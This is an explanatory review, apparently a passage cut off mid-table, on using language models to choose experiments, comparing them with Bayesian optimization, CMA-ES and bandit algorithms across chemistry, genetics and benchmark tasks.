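# Language models as automated experimenters: evidence on exploration, exploitation and prior knowledge

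## How a search for better experiments works, and where a language model enters it

In automated experimentation, a computer program decides which experiment to run next. Chemists use it to raise the yield of a reaction, biologists to find genes that change how a cell behaves, and machine-learning engineers to find training settings that lower a model's error. Statistical programs have done most of this work. Since 2023 researchers have also tried large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model acts as an agent, choosing an experiment, receiving the result and choosing again, sometimes with software tools and sometimes with only a prompt.

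A language model starts a task with prior knowledge, meaning whatever it learned in training. A statistical optimizer usually starts with very little, but it has a well-understood way of learning from results. Most of the disagreement about language models as experimenters is about how much their prior knowledge helps and whether they also learn from their results.

### The loop and its budget

In a self-driving laboratory, software selects the experiments and robots run them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides this cycle into seven steps, from representing current knowledge to updating a model with new data and starting over. Without the robotics, the cycle is a loop of proposing, measuring and revising. The loop needs a strategy because it can't test everything within its budget, which is a fixed number of experiments or a fixed amount of computing time.

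*Sequential closed-loop Bayesian optimization as a guide for organic molecular metallophotocatalyst formulation* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for an organic, light-activated catalyst for a reaction that joins amino acids to aryl halides. Chemists commonly use iridium compounds for this reaction. Combining 20 building blocks of one type with 28 of another gave 560 possible molecules, far too many to make. The team first made six with widely varying computed properties, and the best gave a yield of 39%. They fitted a statistical model to the six results, the model proposed 12 more molecules, and the team made some of those and added the new yields to the model's data. After seven such rounds and 49 more molecules, the best yield was 67%. The team then ran a second search with 18 of the molecules, varying the amount of nickel and the ligand, the molecule that binds to the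 nickel. Testing 107 of the 4,500 possible combinations raised the best yield to 88%.

Exploration means testing options whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them, while exploitation means testing options that already look good. Li and colleagues did both. Some of their early molecules carried phenylamine groups and gave poor yields, and the search stopped proposing molecules of that family after the fifth round. Other tests were of close relatives of the best molecule found so far. The eventual winner shares one of its two building blocks with the best of the six starting molecules. The team then made more of the winner's nearest neighbours, but none did better.

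Each exploratory test takes the place of an exploitative one, and the right split depends on facts the searcher lacks. Too much exploitation keeps the search refining a mediocre family of molecules, while too much exploration ends it with broad knowledge of the options but a poor catalyst. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure 67% was the best in their library. As a check, they made 15 more molecules chosen only for structural variety, and the best of those reached 32%.

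The traditional alternative is to change one variable at a time. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* (2026) calls this effective but inefficient when there are many variables. The method also misses interactions between variables, such as a solvent that works only with one base.

In drug discovery, the aim is often to find as many hits as possible rather than a single best option. A hit is a candidate whose measured effect passes a set threshold. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) limited their gene searches to five rounds of 128 tests. Those 640 tests cover about 3.5% of the more than 18,000 genes.

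### Bayesian optimization, step by step

The standard statistical method for this problem, and the one Li and colleagues used, is Bayesian optimization. It runs as follows.

1. The researcher lists the candidates, or sets ranges for the variables, and decides what to measure.
2. A few starting experiments supply the first data. Many laboratories pick them at random or spread them evenly across the space.
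3. The program fits a surrogate model to the data. The surrogate, often a Gaussian process, gives two numbers for every untested candidate: a predicted result and an uncertainty. Close to a tested candidate the uncertainty is small. Far from all of them it is large, and the prediction drifts back toward the average.
4. An acquisition function turns the two numbers into one score.
5. The laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score, adds the result to the data, and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

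One widely used acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, is simple enough to work by hand:

score = prediction + κ × uncertainty

The number κ (kappa) sets the balance between exploitation, which favors candidates with high predicted results, and exploration, which favors candidates whose results are uncertain. A larger κ leads to more exploration. The example uses three candidate catalysts, with yields in percent.

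| Candidate | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score with κ = 0.5 | Score with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 71 | 74 |
| B | 65 | 10 | 70 | 85 |
| C | 40 | 12 | 46 | 64 |

The rule picks A, the safe choice, when κ is 0.5, and B when κ is 2. B's predicted yield is a little lower than A's, but its true yield could easily be in the seventies. The switch happens at κ = 0.625. C has the largest uncertainty of the three, but the rule would not pick it until κ passed 12.5. Unlike random choice, the rule therefore explores an uncertain option only when the uncertainty leaves room for a good result.

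Suppose the laboratory tests B and measures 58. The surrogate now treats B as known and lowers its estimates for similar candidates. If A and C do not resemble B, their scores stay at 74 and 64, and the laboratory tests A next. Testing B first has used one experiment. Had B measured 80, the estimates for similar candidates would have risen instead, and the search would have moved to a part of the space that testing A first would have left unexplored.

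In practice κ can vary within a round. Li and colleagues drew 12 different values for each round, so that every batch of proposals mixed cautious and adventurous picks. The chemists then chose among the 12, taking into account which starting materials they could get. Other acquisition functions include expected improvement, which scores a candidate by how much it should beat the best result so far, on average.

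Researchers also commonly compare language models with two other classical algorithms, CMA-ES and TPE. CMA-ES samples settings from a Gaussian distribution and, after each batch of results, shifts, stretches or shrinks the distribution to favor settings that did well. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts past settings into good and bad groups, models the distribution of each group, and proposes settings that are typical of the good group and rare in the bad one.

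### Frozen weights, growing context

A language model can sit in the same loop, but feedback, the measured results of earlier experiments in the campaign, reaches it by a different path. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, write the difference down formally. Call the candidate tested at step k xₖ and its result yₖ. A classical optimizer holds parameters θₖ, which for Bayesian optimization describe the fitted surrogate and for CMA-ES the centre, size and shape of the cloud. It proposes from those parameters and then changes them with an update rule U:

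xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ), then θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

For a language model θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training fixed. They stay the same for the whole campaign. What changes is the context cₖ, the text in front of the model, to which the surrounding software π adds each new result:

xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ), then cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

Redko and colleagues reserve the term "prior knowledge" for a language model's frozen weights and count prompts, past results and tool outputs as context. On their account, the model can make good guesses before it has much feedback, but feedback changes only the context, not how the model processes it.

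The equations do not settle whether a language model can learn from experimental results. A Gaussian process with fixed settings is also a fixed formula applied to a growing table of results, and it learns well. In principle, a fixed function of the history can do anything an update rule can. The open question is whether training produced a function that uses experimental histories properly. Adapting to information in the prompt while the weights stay fixed is called in-context learning. Some theorists describe it as a form of implicit Bayesian inference, which would make it well suited to this task. Gupta and colleagues are doubtful. They accept that the transformer, the network design behind language models, can perform Bayesian inference when trained to do so, but they see no obvious reason why learning to predict the next word should produce the same skill.

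The difference between the two cases is that we can calculate how a Gaussian process will respond to a surprising yield from its formula, but we can only find out how a language model will respond by testing it.

### Where the language model sits

The idea developed over about a year. In April 2023, *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysts With In-Context Learning* (Caldas Ramos, Porosoff and colleagues, 2023) used GPT models with frozen weights as the surrogate in an otherwise ordinary Bayesian search. In September, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the statistics altogether with a method called OPRO (optimization by prompting). In December, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, a GPT-4 system with web search, code execution and control of laboratory robots. In one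 test, GPT-4 had up to 20 attempts to find high-yield reaction conditions, with the yields looked up in published data, and it did better than standard Bayesian optimization. Boiko and colleagues knew of the catalyst work and deliberately let the model pick conditions directly. In February 2024, *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLAMBO, which used GPT-3.5 for several tasks within a Bayesian search for good machine-learning settings. BioDiscoveryAgent applied the approach to genetics the same year.

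These systems put the model in different places, and the place matters a good deal for what a success or failure can show.

A language model can be the sole optimizer. In OPRO, the prompt contains a plain-language description of the task and a list of past solutions with their scores, sorted from worst to best. The model writes up to eight new solutions per step, and the software scores them and adds them to the list. No part of the loop computes uncertainty. Yang and colleagues balanced exploration and exploitation through temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. Temperature is a crude replacement for κ, because raising it makes the proposals more varied without directing them toward candidates about which little is known. This was enough for small problems. In one comparison, all three models found the shortest route through 10 cities every time. With 50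 cities, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest route and GPT-3.5's were 133% longer, compared with 9.8% for a simple textbook rule. These models date from 2023 and their successors are far stronger, but OPRO's prompt-only design is still in use.

A language model can be one component of a statistical loop. It may choose the starting points, replace the surrogate, propose candidates for the surrogate to evaluate, or select the acquisition function. *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026) observes that published systems mostly keep the model in such supporting roles and rarely let it plan which evaluations to run. LLAMBO uses the model to choose starting points, make predictions and propose new candidates. Its simplest version estimates uncertainty by asking the model the same question many times and measuring the spread of its answers. Liu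 and colleagues found that these uncertainties were often poorly calibrated, which can misdirect the search. In the example above, if the uncertainty for B were estimated as 2 instead of 10, its score at κ = 2 would fall from 85 to 69, and the search would choose A instead.

A language model can also act as an agent that controls a statistical toolkit. The agent decides when to consult the surrogate, whether to accept its suggestion and when to change its settings, while the toolkit does the numerical work. Sara, a system from Meta and RWTH Aachen University, works this way. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* and point out that this arrangement includes the simpler ones as special cases. If the agent never consults the toolkit, it is the sole optimizer. If it always accepts the toolkit's single suggestion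 and never changes the settings, the result is ordinary Bayesian optimization.

Controllers differ in how often they use the language model. In the system described in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program for the whole campaign. The program runs the repetitive loop without the model, which is used again when something needs interpreting or revising.

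The roles are not sharply separated. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, list LLAMBO as a method that assists Bayesian optimization. Brunzema and colleagues class it with the sole optimizers, because no explicit statistical surrogate remains once the language model makes the predictions. Whether a surrogate remains is the more useful test for judging evidence, because a surrogate will learn from results even if the language model does not.

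### How prior knowledge gets in, and what it is worth

Prior knowledge can shape a campaign by guiding the choice of first experiments, ruling out implausible ones, suggesting relatives of a hit to test, and changing the search space. Human chemists use it in all four ways, so a language model is rarely compared with statistics that are free of prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge should matter most in the first experiments, when there is no feedback yet. A laboratory can choose these at random, as chemists did in *Bayesian optimization for enzyme-catalyzed, site-selective acetylation of carbohydrate OH groups* (2026), drawing eight starting conditions from 10,163. It can also choose them from the literature, as chemists did in *Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes via defluorinative C–C bond formation* (2026). Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 name five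 starting points for tuning tasks and then let a conventional optimizer take over, for 25 trials in all. The model's starting points led to better results than random or evenly spread ones, even when the prompt contained no details of the dataset, but they were less varied. Starting from prior knowledge is itself a form of exploitation, and it gives the surrogate data from a narrower part of the space.

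Brunzema and colleagues instruct the agent Sara to start with a specific setting when it has good reason for one, a bounded region when it is confident only about the region, and evenly spread points when it has no basis for choosing either.

Exclusion removes candidates before anyone tests them. In *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025), chemists listed plausible reagents, solvents and temperatures for a difficult nickel-catalysed reaction. Software then removed impractical combinations, such as temperatures above the solvent's boiling point. That left 88,000 possible conditions, which Bayesian optimization searched in plates of 96 tests. It found conditions with a yield of 76%, while two plates that chemists had designed by hand found none that worked. Here the chemists knew enough to define the set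 of options but not to choose among them. Hur and Lee propose having a language model discard infeasible designs before each round, but they have not yet reported a test of this. Excluding a mixture that would boil away is safe, but excluding one that only looks unpromising risks losing a good candidate.

Prior knowledge also determines which candidates count as similar. When a candidate turns out to be a hit, a Gaussian process raises its predictions for those with similar descriptors. Descriptors are the numbers that encode each candidate, and Li and colleagues used 16 computed properties per molecule. A language model may have learned relations that no such list contains, for example that two genes act in the same pathway. Gupta and colleagues built a method called LLMNN on this idea. Each round, the model picks a handful of promising genes or molecules, and a simple program fills the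 batch with their nearest untested neighbours. The method assumes that similar candidates behave similarly, which Gupta and colleagues found less reliable for molecules than for genes.

Finally, knowledge can change the search space. A standard optimizer searches only the space it is given, so it cannot find the best catalyst if that catalyst lies outside. Li and colleagues widened their space by hand when they moved from choosing molecules to choosing whole reaction recipes. Sara can tighten its search bounds during a run. In a campaign by Möller and colleagues to reach a particular wetting angle for a liquid, the agent concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and advised changing the formulation.

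Suppose 1,000 candidates contain 10 hits and the budget is 50 tests. Random testing finds half a hit on average. If a language model picks a shortlist of 100 that contains 5 of the hits, 50 random tests within it find 2.5 on average. The chance of finding at least one hit rises from about 40% to 97%, which matters even more if the search goes on to test candidates similar to its hits. If the shortlist contains no hits, even testing all 100 candidates on it would find nothing.

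A model that made no use of the experimental results would still get that fivefold gain, so a high number of hits does not by itself show that an agent learned anything during the campaign.

Even a shortlist with a single hit does as well, on average, as random testing. If the shortlist could only be the good one or the empty one, trusting it would yield more hits on average than random testing whenever it had more than a one-in-five chance of being the good one. Splitting the 50 tests evenly between the shortlist and the other 900 candidates uses exploration to protect against errors in the model's knowledge. This yields about 1.4 hits if the shortlist is good and 0.3 if it is empty. In the good case, it gives up a little more than half of the shortlist's gain over random testing.

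## Tests without subject knowledge: bandit problems and unknown functions

An agent that starts with a good shortlist can find many hits without learning anything from its results. To measure learning alone, researchers use tasks where the model's training doesn't help it build a shortlist, such as choosing among buttons with meaningless labels or points on a hidden curve. An agent that reliably does well on such a task must be using its results.

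### Bandits and regret

The standard task of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent chooses among K options, called arms, over T rounds. Each arm gives random rewards around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know, and the agent learns about an arm only by choosing it. A chemist picking among five catalysts whose yields vary from run to run has much the same problem.

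Researchers score the agent by its regret, the reward it lost by not choosing the best arm every time. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the definition in two equivalent forms:

Regret(T) = T × r* − Σₜ r(aₜ) = Σₐ Δ(a) × N(a)

r* is the average payout of the best arm, and r(aₜ) is that of the arm chosen in round t. In the second form, Δ(a) is r* minus the average payout of arm a, and N(a) is the number of times the agent chose arm a.

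In a bandit problem with five arms, where one arm yields a point 60% of the time and the others 40%, each wrong choice loses 0.2 points on average. Over 100 rounds, an agent that spreads its choices evenly makes 80 wrong ones, for an expected loss, or regret, of 16 points. An agent that tries each arm ten times and then sticks with the leader has a regret of 8 if the leader is the best arm, and 18 if it isn't.

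Regret includes the loss from every poor choice. Researchers looking for a catalyst mostly care about the best one they have at the end, so poor choices made while exploring matter less to them than to a bandit player.

### Two ways to fail

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave this five-armed problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They varied the prompt in five ways, which made 32 designs. The arms were either buttons or advertisements, and only some prompts hinted at the need to explore. The history was either a raw list or a table of averages. The model named one arm or gave probabilities for all of them, and it either answered at once or reasoned first. Most runs lasted 100 rounds. Because GPT-4 was expensive, they tested it on only ten representative configurations.

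The more common failure was what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure, in which the agent never chooses the best arm again after some round. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. An agent can't recover from this by playing longer, because it gets no new results from an arm it doesn't choose.

A greedy algorithm, which tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far, fails the same way. There is a 40% chance that the best arm gives no reward on its single trial, and an 87% chance that at least one of the other four does give one. When both happen, the algorithm never returns to the best arm, because the rewarded arm's average always stays above zero. This alone makes it fail in 35% of runs. In simulations, the greedy algorithm never chose the best arm during the second half of 48% of runs, compared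 with 2% for UCB, the bandit version of the upper confidence bound rule, and 1% for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm from its current estimates and picks the highest.

In the other failure, the model kept choosing all the arms about equally often instead of settling on the better ones. GPT-4 did this when the prompt asked for probabilities.

The one configuration that worked was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of averages computed outside the model, and an instruction to reason before answering. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds each, it had a suffix failure rate of 3% and earned about as much as Thompson sampling. The failure rate was 12% when the raw list replaced the table.

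The loss was not visible in total reward over 100 rounds and became clear only at 500. At 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB or Thompson sampling, because many of its runs found the best arm early and kept choosing it. A greedy agent in a campaign of a few dozen experiments may therefore look fine on average, with its losses concentrated in the unlucky campaigns. The amount of noise relative to the gap between arms also matters. On an easier bandit with four arms and a gap of 0.5, most of the GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures.

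### Reading the data, and deciding what to try

The gap between the raw list and the table suggests that arithmetic caused some of the trouble. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this by separating exploitation from exploration. To test exploitation, they gave the model a finished history and asked which arm had done best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, especially with longer histories. GPT-5-mini got every case right.

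Harris and Slivkins then made the payout depend on circumstances as well as on the arm, much as a catalyst's yield depends on the starting material. The agent can no longer rely on a table of averages and has to fit a relationship. GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but a simple linear regression still beat both. The regression had a slight advantage because the true relationship was linear, so they also built a puzzle with described situations, such as objects in a room, and non-linear payouts. Linear regression, now the wrong model, chose correctly only 70% of the time, but every language model they tried did worse, including GPT-5.2.

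A code tool had mixed effects. It lifted GPT-4 above GPT-5.2 on a numerical puzzle, but GPT-4o with the same tool came last on the puzzle with described situations. The GPT-5 models had no code tool in these tests. An agent that can write code could run the regression itself, so the result applies mainly to models that read numbers straight from the prompt, as many of the simpler systems for choosing experiments do.

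To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins had a model pick a few candidates from a large set, then ran the bandit algorithm UCB on those candidates for 1,000 rounds. In one task the arms were 1,682 films and the rewards came from one user's ratings. With ten films to choose, lists from two small open models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-7B, got 18% and 29% more reward than random lists, respectively. With 19 films, they got about 13% more than random lists and about 10% more than a list with one film from each genre.

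The models also did well at proposing research paper titles from abstracts and answers to philosophical questions, but the baselines there were weak. For the questions, the baseline picked random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The film result is the most informative of the three because every method chose from the same list. In all three tasks the options had meaningful names, so the models could use what they had learned in training.

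Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, measured how well language models explore mazes and grids of rooms with hidden rewards. They calculated how much a perfect player could earn using only what the model had discovered. The exploration gap is the difference between the best possible return and this amount. The exploitation gap is the difference between this amount and what the model actually earned. Most models had a large exploration gap, though it was smaller for models with stronger reasoning.

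### People and reasoning models

People also play bandits, and psychologists have recorded how. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, took data from 45 people who had played a two-armed game and 31 who had played a four-armed game with drifting payouts. They put models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through the same games, and fitted one formula to every player's choices:

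P(k) ∝ exp(β × [Q(k) + φ × S(k) + ρ × repeat(k)])

Q(k) is the estimated payout of arm k and S(k) is the uncertainty about it. The last term is a bonus for repeating the previous choice. φ weights uncertainty, as κ does in the upper confidence bound rule, so a positive φ means the player seeks out uncertain arms. A lower β means the choices are more random.

All players did well in the ten-round, two-armed game, and their regrets differed by about as much as one wrong choice adds. Models that answered without reasoning explored mostly at random, and reasoning raised φ. When Zhang and colleagues extended the game to 300 rounds, the models that reasoned most came close to UCB.

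In the drifting game, which was harder, people had the lowest regret. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had a negative φ even when the prompt asked them to think aloud, so they tended to avoid the arms they had the least information about. Reasoning still reduced regret substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms, which assume that payouts stay fixed. A reaction's yield under given conditions doesn't usually drift, so the two-armed game is closer to laboratory work.

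Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested a wider set of models. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the biased one. Only the final answer counted, so the researchers could separate poor choice of tests from poor use of the results. They worked out the best answer from each player's own evidence and compared it with the player's actual answer and the result of ideal play.

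Ideal play succeeds 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who finished averaged about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Extended reasoning improved the use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average but the choice of tests by only 3.0. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at interpreting the evidence, but every model was worse than people at choosing tests.

In this game the best test is always the available button that currently looks most likely to be biased. A greedy player would press the same button, so greed can't explain this result. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of earlier results. The models are worse at using results to decide what to measure next than at using them to answer a question, which is a broader weakness than a preference for safe options.

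The 2024 failure persists in part. Frontier models can now read a simple history correctly, and they explore properly on an easy enough bandit. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a noiseless three-armed bandit with random strings as arm names and a table of averages, and the model's regret equalled UCB's. Recent models still have the problem in harder settings. In the noisy search described in *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), most of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, a September 2026 model run at its lowest reasoning setting, came from exploration.

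Small models still show the original failure. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a bandit like that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In 90% of runs, the model never chose the best arm in the second half. Its average regret was 90, compared with 18 for UCB and an expected 80 for choosing at random among five such arms. Raising the temperature to 1.5 removed these failures and cut regret to 35, but the model then chose the best arm only two-thirds of the time.

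Training on bandit games doesn't always help either. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a model had more suffix failures after this training than before, having learned to settle on an arm sooner.

### Searches with traps

A bandit has a few arms that the agent can try many times, whereas a laboratory search has many more candidates than tests. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three games closer to the laboratory case, each with a trap that rewards early commitment. The score is the best result the agent finds, as a share of the best possible result.

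In HillSearch, the agent looks for the top of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, some branches start well and then stall, while others start poorly and end high. In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches to true or false and learns only how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of the conditions are copies of one that depends on four of the switches.

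Each rival method was a few lines of code. The one for HillSearch spends 80% of its budget on points spread across the range, then searches near the best one. The one for MaxSatSearch tries random settings for half the budget, then flips one switch at a time, starting from the best setting found. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the repeated condition, so 24 random tries have a 79% chance of meeting it at least once. An agent that changes a switch or two at a time gets almost no guidance toward it, because the score doesn't change until all four switches are right.

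| Score with 48 queries | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The simple programs beat all ten model configurations at every budget. A larger budget also helped the models less than it helped the programs. GPT-5's score on HillSearch was 0.85 with 36 queries and 0.72 with 48.

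JafariRaviz and colleagues designed these games to penalize early commitment, and their programs are well suited to such games, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary problems. They also ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort. Medium effort didn't help GPT-5 mini, but the study didn't test a large model with extended reasoning.

JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that four separate runs of 12 queries can't beat the best possible single run of 48, since the single run could include all the same queries. Yet splitting the budget this way raised GPT-5's score on TreeSearch from 0.63 to 0.94, and GPT-5 nano's score on HillSearch, with medium reasoning, from 0.48 to 0.96. Gains this large imply that the models commit too early in a single run. Replacing the history with periodic summaries, which listed the stretches of the curve not yet tried, also raised a small model's HillSearch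 score from 0.33 to as much as 0.62.

### Unknown functions

A search over continuous settings such as temperature and concentration, where each trial returns one number, is closer to laboratory work than a bandit problem is. Redko and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on this kind of search. The prompt gave the allowed ranges and all past trials with their scores, but not the function that produced the scores. Each model had 50 trials per problem, and lower scores were better.

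There were four sets of problems:

- 100 two-variable formulas, built at random from powers, sines and cosines. The score was the absolute value of the formula.
- 100 physical systems, such as springs, pendulums and electrical circuits. The agent had to find two hidden constants that reproduced a target curve at 20 points in time.
- 48 two-variable problems from BBOB, a standard benchmark for optimizers.
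- 48 five-variable problems from the same benchmark.

Redko and colleagues also measured how each method moved through the search space. For coverage, they drew a circle centred on the middle of all the points tried and reaching the farthest one, then divided its area by the area of the search space. In five dimensions, the circle becomes a ball. A single distant trial can raise coverage a good deal, so coverage reflects how far a search reached more than how thoroughly it looked. For straightness, they divided the distance between the first and last trials by the total distance travelled. A straight line scores 1, and a random walk of 50 steps scores about 0.14.

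The table averages the three models and compares them with CMA-ES.

| Problem set | Wins, model to CMA-ES | Coverage, model and CMA-ES | Straightness, model and CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random formulas | 82 to 18 | 35% and 45% | 0.62 and 0.16 |
| Physical systems | 40 to 60 | 22% and 71% | 0.68 and 0.17 |
| BBOB, two variables | 26 to 22 | 26% and 37% | 0.66 and 0.18 |
| BBOB, five variables | 13 to 35 | 20% and 41% | 0.53 and 0.11 |

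The language models moved in nearly straight lines and stayed in a small part of the search space. To see what guided them, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random trials and asked for five more. The next proposal was always close to the best trial so far, regardless of where the latest trial was. Telling the models to imitate Bayesian optimization made no difference. In their written reasoning, the models described following a slope downhill.

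This kind of search suits the random formulas. The score is an absolute value, so it reaches its minimum of zero wherever the formula changes sign, and in two dimensions those places form curves. If a formula changes sign, a downhill path from almost anywhere is likely to meet one of these curves. The method that gets closest to zero then wins, and small steps around the best point found so far are good for that. CMA-ES spends more of its 50 trials away from that point.

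In the physical problems, usually only one pair of constants reproduces the curve. A wrong frequency for a pendulum can still fit better than slightly higher or lower ones, and an agent that stays near its best result won't leave it. With five variables, greedy search also needs more trials for each move. To estimate a slope by small steps, an agent needs one trial at its current point and one more for each variable, which is three trials in two dimensions and six in five. With 50 trials, it can make about 16 downhill moves in two dimensions and eight in five.

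Giving the models more trials didn't help on the five-variable problems, where Redko and colleagues tried it. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost to CMA-ES 12 to 36 with 50 trials and 5 to 43 with 100. More trials might still help on the physical systems, where the models' best result came at trial 46 of 50 on average.

Forcing the models to spread out wasn't enough either. Redko and colleagues placed each model inside a tree search that made it keep branching, which raised coverage to between 79% and 96%. But the plain model beat this version 87 to 13 on the random formulas and 54 to 46 on the physical systems, because the tree search rarely followed up a promising region. They attribute this partly to their own settings. They also tested the models on writing fast code for graphics processors, where prior knowledge does matter.

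### What meaningless labels leave out

Bandit problems and unknown functions test a language model without letting it use subject knowledge, which the optimizer CMA-ES lacks. A poor result shows that the model learns weakly from feedback alone, but the model might still choose better experiments than an optimizer in a field it knows well.

Austin and colleagues measured how much the names of the arms matter in a three-armed bandit. They scored regret from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. In a farming version the arms were fields, and the best field was called "Productive Grassland" and the worst "Arid Desert". Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.15 with random strings as labels, the same as UCB, and 0.10 with the helpful names. Swapping the names of the best and worst fields raised its regret to 0.28. OLMo-3.1 32B went from 0.47 with random strings to 0.01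 with the helpful names and 0.97 with the swapped ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15 with all three sets of field labels, but in a version about recommending clothes its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with swapped ones.

Even random strings don't remove prior knowledge completely. Austin and colleagues found that the models explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive, although the task was otherwise the same. They suggest the models learned in training what scale rewards usually have.

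A model can beat an algorithm that explores correctly when the options have helpful names, because it hardly needs to explore. If the names are swapped so that they mislead, it can do worse than choosing at random, and may not change its choices after seeing the results. Whether a model's knowledge of catalysts or genes is more like the helpful names or the swapped ones depends on the field, and a bandit test with meaningless labels can't measure this.

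## Replays of laboratory data: language models against Bayesian optimization

A test of subject knowledge needs real chemistry or biology, but running one in a laboratory would cost too much. Comparing 24 methods on six reactions would take 57,600 experiments if each method ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on each reaction. Researchers therefore simulate the campaigns using data from past experiments.

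### How a replay works

A replay benchmark uses a table of laboratory measurements covering all, or nearly all, combinations of a set of options. One such table gives the yield of a palladium-catalysed reaction for all 4,608 combinations of 16 aryl halides, 24 additives, four ligands and three bases. The agent sees the options but not the yields. When it proposes a combination, the software looks up the yield.

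Every method searches the same space with the same budget and gets the same yield for the same combination. Researchers know the best result in the table, so they can see how far each search fell short of it. They can also run each method many times, which matters because one lucky early pick can decide the outcome of a campaign.

One of the method's main weaknesses is that its tables come from published papers, which may have been in a model's training data. A model trained on a paper might name the best conditions without searching.

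The other weak point in these comparisons is the Bayesian optimization program used as the baseline. Such programs differ in how they encode the candidates, which acquisition function they use and how they pick the starting experiments. With poor choices, the program may do little better than random selection, so beating it is weak evidence for a language model. A program tuned on the same table of results used for the test is too strong a baseline, because a chemist can't tune on results that don't exist yet.

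### Early results on genes and molecules

The best-known early success came from genetics. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) described an agent that picks the genes to test in a perturbation screen, where biologists switch genes off, or otherwise change their activity, and measure the effect on the cell. In each round, the language model is given the research problem and the results so far, and it chooses the next batch directly, without a trained surrogate or an acquisition function. It can also search for scientific papers and use a second model to criticize its choices.

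Across six datasets, the agent reportedly found 21% more hits on average than Bayesian optimization did, and 46% more on non-essential genes. Essential genes, which a cell can't survive without, are hits in many screens, so a model can guess them from general knowledge. Leaving them out makes the task harder, and the larger gain on the harder task suggests that the model knew more than which genes are often hits. But the screens were already public, so a literature search could in principle find the answers.

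Kristiadi and colleagues (2024) were more doubtful in *A Sober Look at LLMs for Material Discovery*, a study of molecules. They used language models inside an ordinary Bayesian search, either to supply descriptors for a standard surrogate or as the surrogate itself. The models helped only if they had extra training on chemical data. General-purpose models of that period knew too little chemistry to be worth including.

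A year later, Gupta and colleagues reported the opposite of the BioDiscoveryAgent result. Linear bandits and Gaussian process methods consistently beat language-model agents on both gene and molecule tasks. A linear bandit fits a straight-line relation between descriptors and results, and explores where the fit is uncertain. They also found that scrambling the experimental results did not affect the agents' performance. Other researchers interpret this finding differently.

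### Six fully measured reactions

The strongest case for language models comes from chemistry. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) replayed six reaction datasets in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*. They ran 20 campaigns for every method on every dataset. Each campaign consisted of 20 rounds, with one experiment per round.

The table lists the datasets and how well the simplest method, picking combinations at random, did on each. The last column gives the median, across the 20 campaigns, of the best result in each campaign.

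| Reaction and what the chemists measured | Combinations | Best result from random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling, conversion | 960 | 100% |
| Reductive amination, conversion | 768 | 99% |
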